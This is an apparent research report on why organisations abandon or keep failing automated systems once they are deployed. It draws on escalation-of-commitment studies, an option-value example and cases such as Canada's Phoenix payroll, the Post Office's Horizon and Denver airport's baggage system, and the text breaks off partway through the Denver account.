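# Abandoning large automation projects after deployment: the historical record and what it implies for AI

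## What does it mean to abandon a system already in use?

Governments and companies have automated work such as moving luggage, keeping medical records, trading shares and deciding who receives a benefit. Some later switched the automation off, although they had paid for it and people relied on it. Denver's airport gave up its automated baggage system, and exam boards in the United Kingdom withdrew school grades that an algorithm had assigned. AI companies now retire models and whole services that people use every day. Unlike cancelling a plan, stopping a system in use changes the work of everyone who has adapted to it.

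There is little research on abandoning systems already in use. Information systems scholars, who study how organisations use computing, have mostly asked why people adopt new systems. *Toward a refined conceptualization of IS discontinuance* (Soliman and Rinta-Kahila, 2020) reviewed 55 studies of discontinuance published between 1991 and 2017 and found no agreement on what the word meant. Some authors used it for dropping a technology soon after trying it, others for quitting after long use, and a few for using it less.

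### Terms

A deployed system is one whose outputs already affect real work, customers or citizens. *The AI tools that health systems retired in '25*, in Becker's Hospital Review, gives ordinary examples of tools that American hospitals dropped before and after deployment. Baptist Health South Florida had deployed an AI "care navigator" that advised patients where to seek treatment. FMOL Health, in Louisiana, had bought a billing tool but ended the contract before the tool went live.

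Abandoning, or withdrawing, a deployed system means that those in charge of it decide to stop using all or part of it. Baptist Health, for example, abandoned its navigator, which fewer than 100 patients a month used. Nine times out of ten, the navigator directed patients towards urgent or emergency care when somewhere more suitable could have seen them.

Repair means changing a faulty system so that it can stay in use. Nationwide Children's Hospital in Ohio, for example, relaunched and kept its service-desk chatbot after the chatbot's opt-out failed. Replacement means putting another system in the old one's place, as when City of Hope, a Californian cancer centre, dropped a commercial documentation tool over security and privacy concerns and built its own.

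A rollback is a return to an earlier version of a system or to the way people did the work before it. The supermarket chain Lidl went back to its old inventory systems after seven years of developing a replacement. Managers can carry out a rollback only if the old way of working still exists. A fallback is another way of doing the work, manual or automated, that is ready when the system stops. A shop has one if its staff can take cash and write receipts by hand when the tills fail.

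Repair and abandonment can be hard to tell apart. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues (2024) studied 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms and distinguished the two by purpose. Repair is meant to improve an existing system, while abandonment is meant to do away with that piece of automation. In one of their cases, Epic, a supplier of hospital records software, rebuilt its model for predicting sepsis after outside investigators found flaws in it. The second version used different inputs and predicted a different target. Johnson and colleagues count this as repair, which makes sense if the test is whether hospitals went on automating the same task, even though the software itself was replaced.

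Unlike the definition of abandonment used here, theirs includes decisions never to build a system. It is also limited to systems that owners gave up because of actual or potential harm, so it might exclude Baptist Health's navigator, which hardly anyone used.

### Forms of exit

The most complete way to abandon a system is to stop using it and return to manual work. The British exam boards did this when they replaced an algorithm's grades with grades based on teachers' assessments. An organisation that replaces one system with another abandons a product but keeps the work automated, and often remains just as dependent on automation as before.

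Abandonment can also be partial, in two ways. An organisation can halt further rollout. A hospital group that has installed a records system in three of its ten hospitals can stop there, but it must then run two systems side by side. An organisation can also keep a reduced version of the system. Amazon ended work on an experimental recruiting tool after finding that it could not reliably remove the tool's bias against women, but a reduced version reportedly remained in limited use into 2018 (Frimpong 2026, *AI Debris*).

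Several of these forms occurred in 2026 among Chinese AI companion services, which offer conversation with a simulated character. *When AI Companions Disappear* (2026) distinguishes among providers that retired a single feature, those that closed the entire service, and those that continued under restrictions. New national rules took effect on 15 July that year, but according to the paper, the timing alone does not prove that the rules caused the exits.

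Some withdrawals are also officially temporary. The US Federal Trade Commission barred the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using facial recognition for five years. Soliman and Rinta-Kahila treat temporary discontinuance as a separate category, alongside rejection, regressive discontinuance, quitting and replacement. Their scheme follows the stages of a system's life and covers individual users as well as organisations, so it also includes someone taking a month off social media.

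It can be difficult to say when a system was abandoned. Mehrizi, Modol and Nezhad (2019), in *Intensifying to cease*, followed four software companies as they retired the technology underlying their own products, and describe four phases: realisation, reversion, handover and marginalisation. More surprisingly, they found that a company often has to temporarily strengthen some of what keeps the old system going, such as its resources or the staff's knowledge of it. Otherwise the system may fail before anything else can take over. The sample is only four firms in one industry, and all four were replacing ageing products, which is less urgent than escaping from a failure. Still, their account explains why spending on a system can rise after the decision to end it.

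### What deployment changes

Once a system is in service, the organisation around it starts to change as staff move to other jobs or leave. The National Eating Disorders Association in the United States had recently dismissed its helpline staff when activists showed that its chatbot, Tessa, was giving harmful advice. The association withdrew the chatbot, but the people who could have answered the calls had gone. Even where staff remain, their skills may have faded. Frimpong argues that organisations wrongly expect human judgement to return by itself after the software is turned off.

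An organisation that abandons a system after converting its files to a new format must convert them back or keep a way to read both formats. Staff may also have copied the system's outputs, such as a risk score or a category, into a client's file, where later readers take them for established facts.

Abandoning a system also means dealing with its dependencies, which are the other systems, processes or groups of people that can't function without it. Johnson and colleagues found that owners could drop a stand-alone chatbot much more easily than an algorithm embedded in a bureaucracy, where removal set off what they call a "domino effect". After courts ruled against algorithms that set home-care hours for disabled people, officials scrambled to devise another process and train human assessors. The burden can vary widely even within one trade. Among the companies that Mehrizi and colleagues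 studied, the smallest had about ten clients and a single product to move, while one of the largest had around 1,000 clients and some 40 interlinked products.

Software engineers face a small version of this problem when they remove an API, the interface through which other programs call a service. The recommended practice is to mark the API as outdated, warn the developers who use it, point them to an alternative and only then remove it. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) treats this as a useful reference point for retiring AI models, but notes that people who talk to a model depend on it differently from how a program depends on an API.

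Finally, a deployed system has already made decisions, such as cutting someone's care or rejecting a job application, and switching it off does not reverse them. Redress means correcting those decisions and compensating the people they harmed. Johnson and colleagues found that most owners who withdrew a deployed algorithm left its earlier decisions standing.

### Two cancellations before full use

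None of this affected the British government when it dropped its digital ID scheme in July 2026. Keir Starmer, then prime minister, had announced the previous September that anyone taking a job in the country would need the ID, which would be held on a phone. Full Fact's *Is Labour on track to introduce mandatory digital IDs* (2026) describes the retreat. In January 2026 the government agreed to accept other forms of digital ID, such as biometric passports, for the same checks. A bill still appeared in that year's King's Speech, which sets out the laws a government plans to pass, but Andy Burnham cancelled the scheme shortly before becoming prime minister on 20 July. By then a cross-party committee of lawmakers had called it a "fiasco", according to Reuters' *Next UK prime minister Andy Burnham drops digital ID scheme* (2026), and nearly 3 million people had signed a petition against it.

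Cancelling the ID scheme was easy, apart from the political embarrassment. In *Andy Burnham's ID card surprise is very unsurprising*, a comment for the Institute for Government think tank, Dunlop and Rutter observe that technical work had not started and that Burnham stopped "before the point of no return". About 60 people were working on the project, mainly on a public consultation and the bill. No citizen held the new ID, and employers could keep checking the same documents as before.

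The money saved was mostly hypothetical too. SC Media's *UK government scraps controversial digital ID card scheme* (2026) gives a projected cost of £1.8 billion over three years and reports that the new government plans to spend the savings on a tax cut for household electricity bills. Dunlop and Rutter argue that there are no savings to spend, because the government's spending review had never funded the scheme. Their reading is stronger, since cancelling unfunded spending releases no cash. The cancellation also didn't solve the problem that the scheme was meant to address. In September 2026, *Managing digital identity*, a report by the National Audit Office, which examines public spending, found that public services still identify the same person by different numbers and struggle to link the records.

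In the second, smaller case, *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026) reports that Nebraska Medicine, an American hospital group, ended a pilot of an AI tool for its cancer registry, the database in which a hospital logs its cancer cases, when accuracy peaked near 80%. Hostility to AI probably doesn't explain the decision, since the group has put more than 25 AI tools of its own into service, each after a vote by its senior executives (Gamble, *Inside Job*). A pilot normally runs beside the established process, so ending it leaves that process in place. The same 80% accuracy would have been a harder problem if the registry's staff had moved on and researchers had already used the tool's entries.

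### Four kinds of cost

Sunk cost is money already spent that no decision can recover, such as the estimated half a billion euros Lidl had put into its inventory project when it abandoned the project. Running cost is what it takes to keep a system going. In a 2013 survey that Mehrizi and colleagues cite, US federal agencies spent 70% of a $62 billion annual technology budget on maintaining old systems. Abandoning a system can save its running costs, but only after any period of running it alongside a replacement has ended.

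Exit cost is the cost of stopping, including contract penalties, replacement, retraining and compensation. It is separate from sunk cost in principle, but the two tend to grow together. In a survey of 112 senior information-systems managers, the business scholar Furneaux found that heavier investment in a system and greater complexity were associated with higher perceived risk in replacing it, and that higher perceived risk was associated with weaker intentions to replace it. The survey measured intentions, which often differ from what people do. Still, the findings complicate the textbook advice to ignore sunk costs, because past spending cannot be recovered but may have created the dependencies that make leaving expensive.

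The fourth kind is harm to outsiders, meaning people who neither chose the system nor control it. This harm may never appear in the owner's accounts. When Arkansas used an algorithm to cut home-care hours, the harm fell first on the people who lost care. A court settlement later required the state to pay $460,000 to three of them, which made part of the harm an exit cost for the state. Hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. An owner who compares only running cost with exit cost can therefore find it cheaper to keep a system whose harm outweighs its value.

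### Why the evidence is hard to read

Many withdrawals are never made public. A hospital that lets a contract lapse has no reason to announce it, and Frimpong notes that sectoral regulators do not track the retirement of AI systems. The hospital examples above are public because executives described them to a trade publication, and executives can choose which stories to tell. The same few cases also recur in the press. Baptist Health's virtual navigator appeared again a year later in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying* (Bruce, 2026), so a tally of press reports would probably count that withdrawal twice.

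Famous failures, by contrast, are overrepresented, because lawsuits, audits and press investigations produce the documents that researchers need. Johnson and colleagues drew much of their material from databases of AI incidents and picked cases with enough public information to build a timeline. Owners had abandoned 24 of the 40 systems, but because of how the sample was chosen, that share is not an abandonment rate for algorithms in general. The sample probably also overstates the role of scandal, since a system whose owner dropped it because they lost interest or wanted to save money would rarely enter such a database.

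Motives are even harder to determine. Few owners in the 40 cases publicly explained their decision, and those who did often cited harm. Johnson and colleagues suspect that unstated reasons, such as shareholder pressure or financial projections, also played a part. Amazon's recruiting tool is among the best-known withdrawals, but Amazon has never published a post-mortem, and no independent account shows whether recruiters who had seen the tool's scores kept favoring the same kinds of candidates after it was withdrawn.

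## Why do organisations keep running systems that fail?

Organisations often keep a failing system in service for years after they have learned of its faults. Psychologists attribute this to decision makers' reluctance to admit a mistake or to waste money they have already spent. Some economists counter that keeping the system can be the better choice when abandoning it is expensive and the future is uncertain. Political scientists look at who would lose if the system were abandoned, and information systems scholars look at how much other work depends on it.

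### Escalation of commitment

Escalation of commitment means putting more resources into a failing course of action because of earlier investment in it. Staw (1976), in *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, tested the idea on business students, who played a senior executive in a company with falling earnings. One group chose which of two divisions would receive the whole of a $10 million research budget, while a comparison group read that somebody else had made the choice. The students then read the results for the next five years. Half learned that the chosen division had kept losing money while the other recovered, and half learned the opposite. They then divided another $20 million between the divisions as they liked.

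*Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) reports that, among the 119 students who had made the first choice themselves, those whose division had done badly gave it 64.8% of the new money, while those whose division had done well gave it 46.0%. Students who had inherited someone else's decision favoured the failing division less strongly. Staw attributed the tendency to self-justification, in which people who feel responsible for a bad choice spend more in the hope of proving it right.

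Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Armstrong and colleagues kept Staw's figures but replaced the research budget with an advertising budget and, in a later experiment, a product-design budget. In their first experiment, the students reinvested almost the same share after bad news (57.8%) as after good news (58.8%). Across seven comparisons with 365 participants, the difference was in the same direction as Staw's only twice, and it was not statistically significant either time.

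Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, in Economics and Business Review (2021), gave Staw's original text, translated into Polish, to 365 participants. Participants gave more money to whichever product was doing better, and who had made the first choice had no measurable effect. But Staw had asked the students in the responsible group to justify their first choice in writing, and Białek and colleagues dropped that step because they thought it made the test less clear. If escalation comes from a need to justify oneself, dropping the step may have removed part of its cause.

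Other results fall in between. The preregistered *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw. In an economics experiment, *Escalating commitment to a failing course of action* (Martens and Orzen, 2021) found that people reacted differently to bad news when it came with a financial loss and they had made the original investment themselves. Responsibility probably matters under some conditions, but the experiments have not settled which.

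Even Staw's original result does not show that anyone chose badly. As Armstrong and colleagues point out, the students could not work out the return on either division, so it was reasonable to fund either one, including the struggling division, which might have needed the money more.

The evidence on sunk costs is easier to interpret, because the experiments include choices where one option is clearly better. Arkes and Blumer (1985), in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*, asked students to imagine that they had paid $100 for a ski trip to Michigan and $50 for a trip to Wisconsin that they expected to enjoy more. The two trips fell on the same weekend, and neither ticket was refundable. Only 28 of the 61 students chose the Wisconsin trip.

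In another experiment, students acted as the president of a company developing a plane that radar could not detect. A competitor had just begun selling one that was faster and far more economical. When the project was 90% complete, 41 of 48 students wanted to spend the rest of the research budget on finishing it. When the company had not begun, only 10 of 60 wanted to start. Arkes and Blumer asked two other groups to rate the plane's chances of financial success from 0 to 100. Students with a project under way gave an average of 41, and those without one gave 34. Students thus tended to be both more optimistic and more willing to spend when the company had already spent money, though the experiment could not show whether the optimism caused the willingness or the reverse. Students who had taken economics courses were no less prone to the sunk-cost effect.

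Arkes and Blumer explain the sunk cost effect partly through prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's model of how people weigh gains and losses. In that model, each further loss of the same size hurts less than the one before, so someone who has already lost 100 million will hardly feel another 10 million but would feel a recovery strongly. Stopping also makes the loss certain, and people particularly dislike certain losses.

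Arkes and Blumer think people continue projects they have already spent money on because they don't want to appear wasteful. In 1981 Senator Sasser defended an unfinished American waterway by arguing that stopping it would be "a serious waste of funds already invested". *Revisiting the Psychology of Waste*, a later replication of Arkes's work on this motive, reproduced the results of two of three studies. In one of those two, participants rated minimising waste as their most important reason.

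Most of these experiments concern unfinished projects, where one more payment might produce something useful. A deployed system is closer to the season tickets in Arkes and Blumer's field experiment. The ticket office at a university theatre charged some buyers the full $15 and gave others, chosen at random, a discount of $2 or $7. Over the first five plays, those who had paid full price used 4.11 tickets on average, against 3.32 and 3.29 in the discount groups. Over the last five, the groups did not differ significantly. If the effect of past spending fades within months, it cannot be the main reason why an organisation keeps a system for ten or twenty years. But one theatre season is weak evidence, and an organisation that pays for repairs every year also incurs new sunk costs every year.

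Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) statistically combined more than 160 studies in their meta-analysis, *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy*. They found strong evidence that earlier spending of money and time goes together with escalation. This carries more weight than any single classroom experiment, although a meta-analysis can overstate an effect if researchers don't publish experiments that showed no effect.

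Evidence from real computing projects comes mostly from surveys and case studies. *Cutting Your Losses*, by Keil and Montealegre in MIT Sloan Management Review, cites a survey in which information systems auditors judged that 30% to 40% of all IT projects showed some degree of escalation. "Some degree" is vague, and the auditors were judging projects, not systems in long service. In one extreme case, California began building a computer system in 1992 to track child-support payments, under a three-year, $75.5 million contract. By 1995 the estimated cost had reached $260 million. In January 1997 independent assessors concluded that the state would probably never solve the system's problems, but the state did not cancel it until November. The final cost may have reached $345 million. Keil and Montealegre also describe four phases by which organisations get out of such projects, based on the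 case of Denver airport's baggage system.

### When waiting is the better bet

Continuing with a failing system can be rational for a manager even when it is bad for the organisation. Armstrong and colleagues note that a manager whose career depends on avoiding bad decisions may support a project until it succeeds, because stopping it would put a failure on the record. Nicholas Berente of the University of Notre Dame and colleagues studied the reasoning of people who keep failing projects going. Mendoza College of Business' *When commitment to failing projects is perfectly rational* presents their work as a challenge to the assumption that such people are simply mistaken.

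Persistence can also be rational for the organisation as a whole. Avinash Dixit's *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* (1989) models a firm that must pay to open and pay to close, and that does not know where prices will go. The firm stays open past the point where its revenue stops covering its running costs, which is when a simple textbook model would have it close, because prices may recover and it would have to pay to open again. Economists call the value of keeping both choices open "option value".

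An invented example shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose that leaving a system costs 60 now, and that the system loses 10 a year, which its owner pays at the end of each year. A repair due in one year would turn the loss into a permanent gain of 20 a year. At a discount rate of 10%, under which 110 next year is worth 100 today, that gain would be worth 20 / 0.1 = 200 at the time of the repair. The owner can exit now, or wait a year and exit only if the repair fails. If the repair has a chance p of working, the expected result of waiting, in next year's money, is

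−10 + 200p − 60(1 − p) = 260p − 70.

Paying 60 now is equivalent to paying 66 in a year, so waiting is better when 260p − 70 is greater than −66, or when p exceeds 4/260 (about 1.5%).

The threshold is this low because a year's delay costs the owner only 4. The system loses 10 during the year, but putting off the exit bill saves 6 in interest. If the repair works, the owner gains a system worth 200 and never pays the exit cost of 60. A higher exit cost makes waiting more attractive. Above 100, the interest saved is greater than the yearly loss, and the owner does best to keep the system even with no hope of repairing it.

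Now suppose the system also does 30 a year of harm to outsiders until exit or repair. Counting that harm raises the net cost of a year's delay from 4 to 34, and the threshold from about 1.5% to 34/260, or about 13%. If the chance of repair is between those two thresholds, an owner that counts only its own losses will wait, although exit would be better once outsiders' losses are included.

The gap widens if the owner faces the same choice every year. If the chance of repair were 5% each year, the owner would calculate every time that waiting was better, and about 60% of such systems (0.95^10) would still be failing after ten years.

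| Choice, with a 5% chance of repair each year | Value to the owner | Value including harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Exit now | −60 | −60 |
| Wait one year, then exit if the repair fails | −52 | −79 |
| Wait until a repair works | 0 | −200 |

Waiting indefinitely has an expected value of zero because the expected yearly gain from repair, 5% of 200, equals the yearly loss of 10. For the owner, that is better than paying 60 to leave. Counting the harm makes waiting indefinitely the worst of the three choices.

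The example assumes that the owner knows the true chance of repair, but real owners may overestimate it. Arkes and Blumer's students rated a project's chances seven points higher when money had already gone into it. An owner who made the same error would estimate a true 8% chance as 15%, which is above the 13% threshold, and would wait when it ought to leave. Owners should also lower their estimates as repairs fail. After eight failures, the ninth repair is probably less likely to work than the first was, so an owner who still assumes 5% is ignoring the earlier results.

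An organisation that delays abandoning a failing system can still limit how many people the faults affect while it tries to fix them. The US Department of Veterans Affairs did this when it halted further installations of its new health-record system.

### Who would lose from an ending

Political scientists began to study how public policies end in the 1970s, partly because they saw so few examples. In *Policy Termination as a Political Process* (1976), Eugene Bardach argued that officials have little reason to end a policy. Doing so means admitting that it was a mistake and hurting people who had relied on it in good faith, while the political rewards usually go to those who start something new. Bardach thought policies were more likely to be ended after a change of government, or when officials reduced the harm to those who stood to lose.

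Peter deLeon's *Public Policy Termination: An End and a Beginning* (1978) gives a fuller list of obstacles to ending a policy. People are reluctant to think about endings. Governments build institutions to last, and those institutions adapt in order to survive. Coalitions form among the people who would lose, often with allies inside and outside the agency, and the law may protect them. Ending a policy also takes political effort and money, including what is needed to put something else in its place.

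Robert Behn studied how Massachusetts closed its reform schools for young offenders in the early 1970s. His *How to Terminate a Public Policy: A Dozen Hints for the Would-be Terminator* (1978) advises against publicly raising the idea of ending a policy beforehand, because the warning gives opponents time to organise. It also suggests drawing attention to the harm the policy does, accepting that spending may rise in the short term, and presenting the change as the adoption of something better.

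The advice about short-term spending applies well to software, since an organisation that replaces a system usually has to run both for a time. Surprise is a poor fit because replacing software takes long preparation that can't be kept secret. A legislature can repeal a law overnight, but a payroll department needs months to clean its records, retrain its staff and test the replacement, and it has to tell people what is coming to do any of this.

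Furneaux and Michael Wade, another business scholar, built a model specifically for computer systems in *An Exploration of Organizational Level Information Systems Discontinuance Intentions* (2011). They weighed forces for change, such as a system's shortcomings and dwindling technical support, against sources of inertia, such as past investment and the system's ties to other technology. The senior technology managers they surveyed in American organisations were more likely to intend to replace a system that lacked needed capabilities, had little support or had few links to other systems.

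Surprisingly, past investment was not a significant obstacle to abandoning a system. Furneaux's survey of 112 managers suggested that it may hold managers back mainly by creating dependencies, and less because they are reluctant to write money off.

These explanations imply different outcomes. If leaders keep a failing system to justify having chosen it, new leaders who did not choose it should be willing to abandon it. If a coalition of defenders keeps it in use, it should be abandoned when they lose interest. But if too much other work depends on it, it can stay in use long after everyone involved wants to be rid of it. The Canadian government's payroll system and the British Post Office's branch accounting system both stayed in service after disastrous failures, and together they test all three expectations.

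### Phoenix

Canada's federal government launched the Phoenix pay system in February 2016. IBM had adapted it from commercial software to replace a payroll system about 40 years old, and the government expected to save about C$70 million a year. Phoenix underpaid some public servants, overpaid others and left some with no pay at all. In 2017 Michael Ferguson, then the auditor general, found that more than 150,000 employees were waiting for the government to deal with their pay requests, and that outstanding errors totalled over half a billion dollars.

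Escalation helps explain the launch. Ferguson's 2018 report describes executives who removed functions and cut back testing to stay within budget and on schedule, then went ahead despite clear warnings. It calls the project an "incomprehensible failure" of management and oversight.

Self-justification explains much less of what has happened since. The ministers in office at the launch had come to power less than four months earlier and could blame the previous government for the project. They set aside money in their 2018 budget to look for a replacement, but Phoenix was still paying federal employees eight years later. Phoenix also had no coalition of defenders, since the unions wanted it gone as much as anyone.

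The Canadian government depended on Phoenix, its pay system. Before the launch, it had cut about 1,200 pay advisers' jobs across its departments and set up a central pay office in Miramichi, New Brunswick, with about 550 staff. People who knew how to correct complicated pay files by hand had left, and the old system was no longer available as a fallback. Any replacement must also cope with the complexity that Phoenix could not handle. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, reports that the new system must handle about 150 collective agreements in more than 100 departments and agencies. The government could not stop paying people while it looked for something better, and in 2024 Phoenix made 13.4 million payments worth C$40.1 billion.

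The search for a replacement was slow. Officials tried products from several suppliers, began testing Dayforce, a commercial payroll system, in 2021, and chose it in 2025. In January 2026 the department in charge of pay shortened the planned move by about three years, partly to avoid the cost and difficulty of running two pay systems side by side, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada (2026). The auditors warned that the faster schedule could lead to the kind of pay problems that followed the launch of Phoenix.

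Phoenix's old errors also make it harder to replace. The auditors warn that if the government moves to Dayforce before clearing the backlog of unprocessed pay cases, it could carry existing mistakes into the new system. The government therefore has to spend money on the system it is abandoning, much as the software companies that Mehrizi and colleagues studied had to strengthen their old products before retiring them. The Government of Canada's *Integrated strategy for human resources and pay* set a target of closing 122,500 backlog and priority cases between April 2025 and June 2026, partly to prepare for a first Dayforce pilot. Most of these were backlog cases, and officials had completed 72% of those by the end of December 2025.

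Repair has had some success. By 25 March 2026, the number of transactions waiting at the central pay office was 65% below its January 2018 peak (Government of Canada, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts*, 2026). According to a Government of Canada progress report, each fortnight's payroll is 98.8% accurate on average. If that figure counts individual payments, the other 1.2% would be about 160,000 wrong payments a year at 2024 volumes. These gains could be used to defend the decision to wait, but they took years, and employees bore much of the burden in that time. The government later agreed to pay each affected employee general damages of up to C$2,500.

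The total cost is uncertain. PIPSC, a union for professional staff, put it at C$5 billion in *Phoenix Pay System* in February 2026, ten years after the launch. The official estimate for moving to Dayforce is a further C$4.2 billion. Global Payroll Association's *Phoenix backlog must be cleared to avoid old errors infecting new system* reports that Karen Hogan, the current auditor general, called that estimate "rough" and expected the real cost to be higher. Every department will have to change how it works, and the auditors have asked the government to include those transition costs in its estimates. They also want it to measure whether processing pay will cost less with Dayforce than with Phoenix. Another union, PSAC, complained in *Don't hide the cost of Phoenix* that the Treasury Board, which oversees federal spending, had recommended ending public reporting of Phoenix's costs. Without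 those figures, outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the government waited too long to replace Phoenix.

### Horizon

The British Post Office began installing Horizon, its branch accounting system, in 1999. Horizon had started as a joint project with the government's benefits agency, which wanted to pay benefits by swipe card. The government dropped the card in May 1999, but the Post Office kept the rest of the system. ICL, a British computer company that later became part of Fujitsu, built and ran Horizon.

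The Post Office's Horizon software recorded what each branch sold and how much cash it should hold. When faults produced false shortfalls, the Post Office blamed the sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most of its branches. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 people of theft, fraud or false accounting in cases that relied on Horizon's data, and the Post Office itself prosecuted about 700 of them. Some of those convicted went to prison, and others lost their homes and businesses. Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry, reported in July 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result.

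For its first twenty years, Horizon survived largely because the Post Office denied that it was failing. Sir Peter Fraser, the High Court judge who ruled against the Post Office in December 2019, described its position as "the 21st century equivalent of maintaining that the earth is flat". Self-justification fits this case much better than it fits Phoenix. In July 2013 the barrister Simon Clarke advised the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known bugs, which threw doubt on convictions that relied on the witness's evidence. From then on, admitting that Horizon was unreliable would have meant reopening criminal cases and compensating the people convicted. The Post Office went on defending the system until it lost the 2019 case.

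The way the Post Office handled shortfalls also kept the damage out of its own accounts. It held sub-postmasters liable for missing money, and many paid from their savings rather than face prosecution. An accounting error that should have cost the Post Office money could therefore bring money in. The owner in the invented example loses 10 a year and so has some reason to leave, but the Post Office could treat a false shortfall as a debt someone else owed, which left almost all of the harm out of the calculation. The error was also harder to expose because English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence to the contrary, and sub-postmasters had little access to the records that might have provided it.

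After the 2019 judgment the Post Office had little left to defend, and its leaders said they wanted to replace Horizon. It had already tried more than once. In 2010 it moved branches to Horizon Online, a new version also supplied by Fujitsu. In the mid-2010s it hired IBM to build a replacement, then gave up and stayed with Fujitsu. It later began developing its own system, the New Branch IT programme. In 2024 the trade magazine Computer Weekly revealed that the programme's expected cost had risen from £180 million to £1.1 billion, and that government reviewers had rated it unachievable in its current form. The Post Office then dropped the plan to build everything itself and began looking for outside suppliers.

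The Post Office kept Horizon partly for reasons similar to those that kept Phoenix running. About 11,500 branches use Horizon for services including parcels, pensions and everyday banking for customers of some 30 banks. Closing it without a replacement would have left many small towns with nowhere to deposit cash. The Post Office also relied on Fujitsu for much of the knowledge needed to run the software. It repeatedly extended Fujitsu's contract, even after the company had publicly apologised for its part in the scandal and accepted a moral duty to contribute to compensation.

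Repairs again weakened the case for abandoning the system quickly. Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" but that the version in use from 2017 was far more reliable. That judgment gave the Post Office a reason to keep the system running while it looked for a replacement, but it did not restore trust. When YouGov surveyed sub-postmasters for the inquiry in 2024, many still reported discrepancies they could not explain.

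By mid-2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress to over 7,000 claimants, with many claims still open, and Fujitsu had earned more than £2 billion from Horizon. In 2024 Parliament took only months to pass a law quashing the convictions of hundreds of sub-postmasters. But Horizon was still in service in 2025, and the Post Office expected to depend on it for several more years, because the branches had no other way to keep their accounts.

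## How did Denver airport and the London Stock Exchange get out?

Phoenix and Horizon stayed in service because nobody had another way to do their work. The people in charge of two failing projects in Denver and London found another way and stopped the projects. Denver's city government gave up most of an automated baggage system in 1994, before its new airport opened, and United Airlines switched off the rest in 2005. The London Stock Exchange cancelled Taurus, a system for transferring shares electronically, in March 1993 without ever using it. Keil and Montealegre drew their four-phase model from the Denver case, then applied it to Taurus.

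### An airport that could not open without its machine

Denver began building a new airport in 1989 to replace Stapleton, whose neighbours opposed expansion. The site was twice the size of Manhattan, and the farthest concourse was about a mile from the terminal. In August 1990 the consulting firm Breier Neidle Patrone Associates (BNP) told the city that an automated baggage system for the whole airport would probably not be ready by the planned opening in October 1993, so the city chose tugs and carts, small tractors pulling trailers of bags.

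The city dropped this plan within a year, according to the chronology in *Denver International Airport* (1995) by the General Accounting Office (GAO), then the audit agency of the US Congress. United, the city's largest airline, wanted automation so that connecting passengers' bags would reach their next flights quickly. In June 1991 it agreed to sign a 30-year lease, and in July the city decided to automate all three concourses. The aviation director at the time said that baggage experts at United and American Airlines had promised it could be done by October 1993. Gryszkowiec (1995), a GAO director, pointed out in testimony to Congress, also titled *Denver International Airport*, that the city had picked the option most likely to miss the opening date out of the five the consultants had compared.

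Several airlines wrote to the city in February 1992 to question whether the automated baggage system would work and whether they could afford it. But in May the city gave BAE Automated Systems, a Texas company, a $195.6 million contract to design, build and test it. The system was meant to use computers to send some 4,000 carts along more than 17 miles of track at up to 24 miles per hour, and to get each bag to its plane within 20 minutes of check-in. A year later, a city engineer found that BAE had not started writing the software for a key system that would steer the carts. By then the city had already moved the airport's opening to late December 1993.

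*Crash and Carry*, a January 1994 article in the Denver weekly Westword, described the airport's lack of a backup by then as one of the few undisputed facts about the project. American Banker's *United helps cover Denver airport's delay* reported in 1994 that the city's agreement with the airlines barred it from opening the airport without a fully operating automated system. That year United agreed to let the airport open with automation on two of the three concourses, and paid $26.4 million towards the cost of the delay.

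### The first exit, 1994

In an early test in January 1994, BAE sent 32 bags around a simple circuit and temporarily lost one. On another concourse, the motors burned out almost at once. A large-scale test in February failed badly, and at the end of April the city invited reporters to watch BAE move 7,000 bags. They saw clothes and other belongings in piles under the tracks. A BAE vice president said afterwards that it "certainly wasn't a success" (Los Angeles Times, *Luggage System Lagging in Denver*).

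GAO's *New Denver Airport* (1994) explains how one fault led to the next. A light sensor on a conveyor belt could not detect bags already piled up, so the system kept unloading more onto the pile. After a jam, the computers lost track of which carts were full. When the system restarted, it loaded bags into full carts, and the bags fell onto the track and jammed the carts again. Elsewhere, the belts and carts were not synchronized, so bags fell between them.

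In May, Denver's mayor, Wellington Webb, postponed the airport's opening indefinitely. At first he insisted on seeing the baggage system work before it opened. But the city had been making payments on its construction bonds since January, and the income from Stapleton could not cover both those payments and the running costs of two airports. By the autumn the shortfall was between $18 million and $19 million a month, and BAE could not predict when the system would be ready.

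The city hired another consulting firm, Logplan, which recommended building a conventional baggage system to use until the automated one was finished. The city agreed in July. At the time, GAO estimated that the conventional system would cost $51 million, less than three months of the shortfall. Building it was worthwhile if it let the airport open even three months sooner, regardless of the money already spent on automation.

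Planning for tugs and carts from the start would have been cheaper. Workers had to enclose parts of a parking garage as sorting areas, cut holes in the terminal walls for conveyor belts and alter the ventilation in the tunnels to clear exhaust fumes. The final price was about $63 million, while BNP had estimated in 1990 that a tug-and-cart system would cost $5 million. *The Baggage System at Denver*, an article on the system's design, advises airports to install a backup alongside any automated system from the beginning. The gap between the two figures supports that advice, though they may not cover the same work.

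United objected to the change. The city expected tugs to deliver bags in 20 to 25 minutes, but United thought the most remote gates could take 50, and it expected to need 600 baggage workers in addition to its existing 1,100. In September the city, United and BAE reached a compromise. United took over the project and dealt with BAE directly, and BAE would complete a simpler system for United's Concourse B, running at 30 bags a minute on each line instead of 65. The city agreed to spend about $35 million on the modifications.

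The airport opened on 28 February 1995, 16 months late. The automated system carried United's normal-sized outgoing bags and its oversized incoming ones, such as skis. People with tugs and carts moved almost everything else.

Most of what the city gave up in 1994 had never served a passenger, so by this report's definitions its decision was closer to cancelling a project before launch than to abandoning a deployed system. The part United kept did go into service, and the airline took another ten years to abandon it.

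### The second exit, 2005

In August 1995, the city still planned to extend automation to Concourse A. According to Westword's *An Airport Divided*, the equipment there was sitting unused a year later, and the airlines on that concourse were content to leave it that way even though the city charged them for part of its cost.

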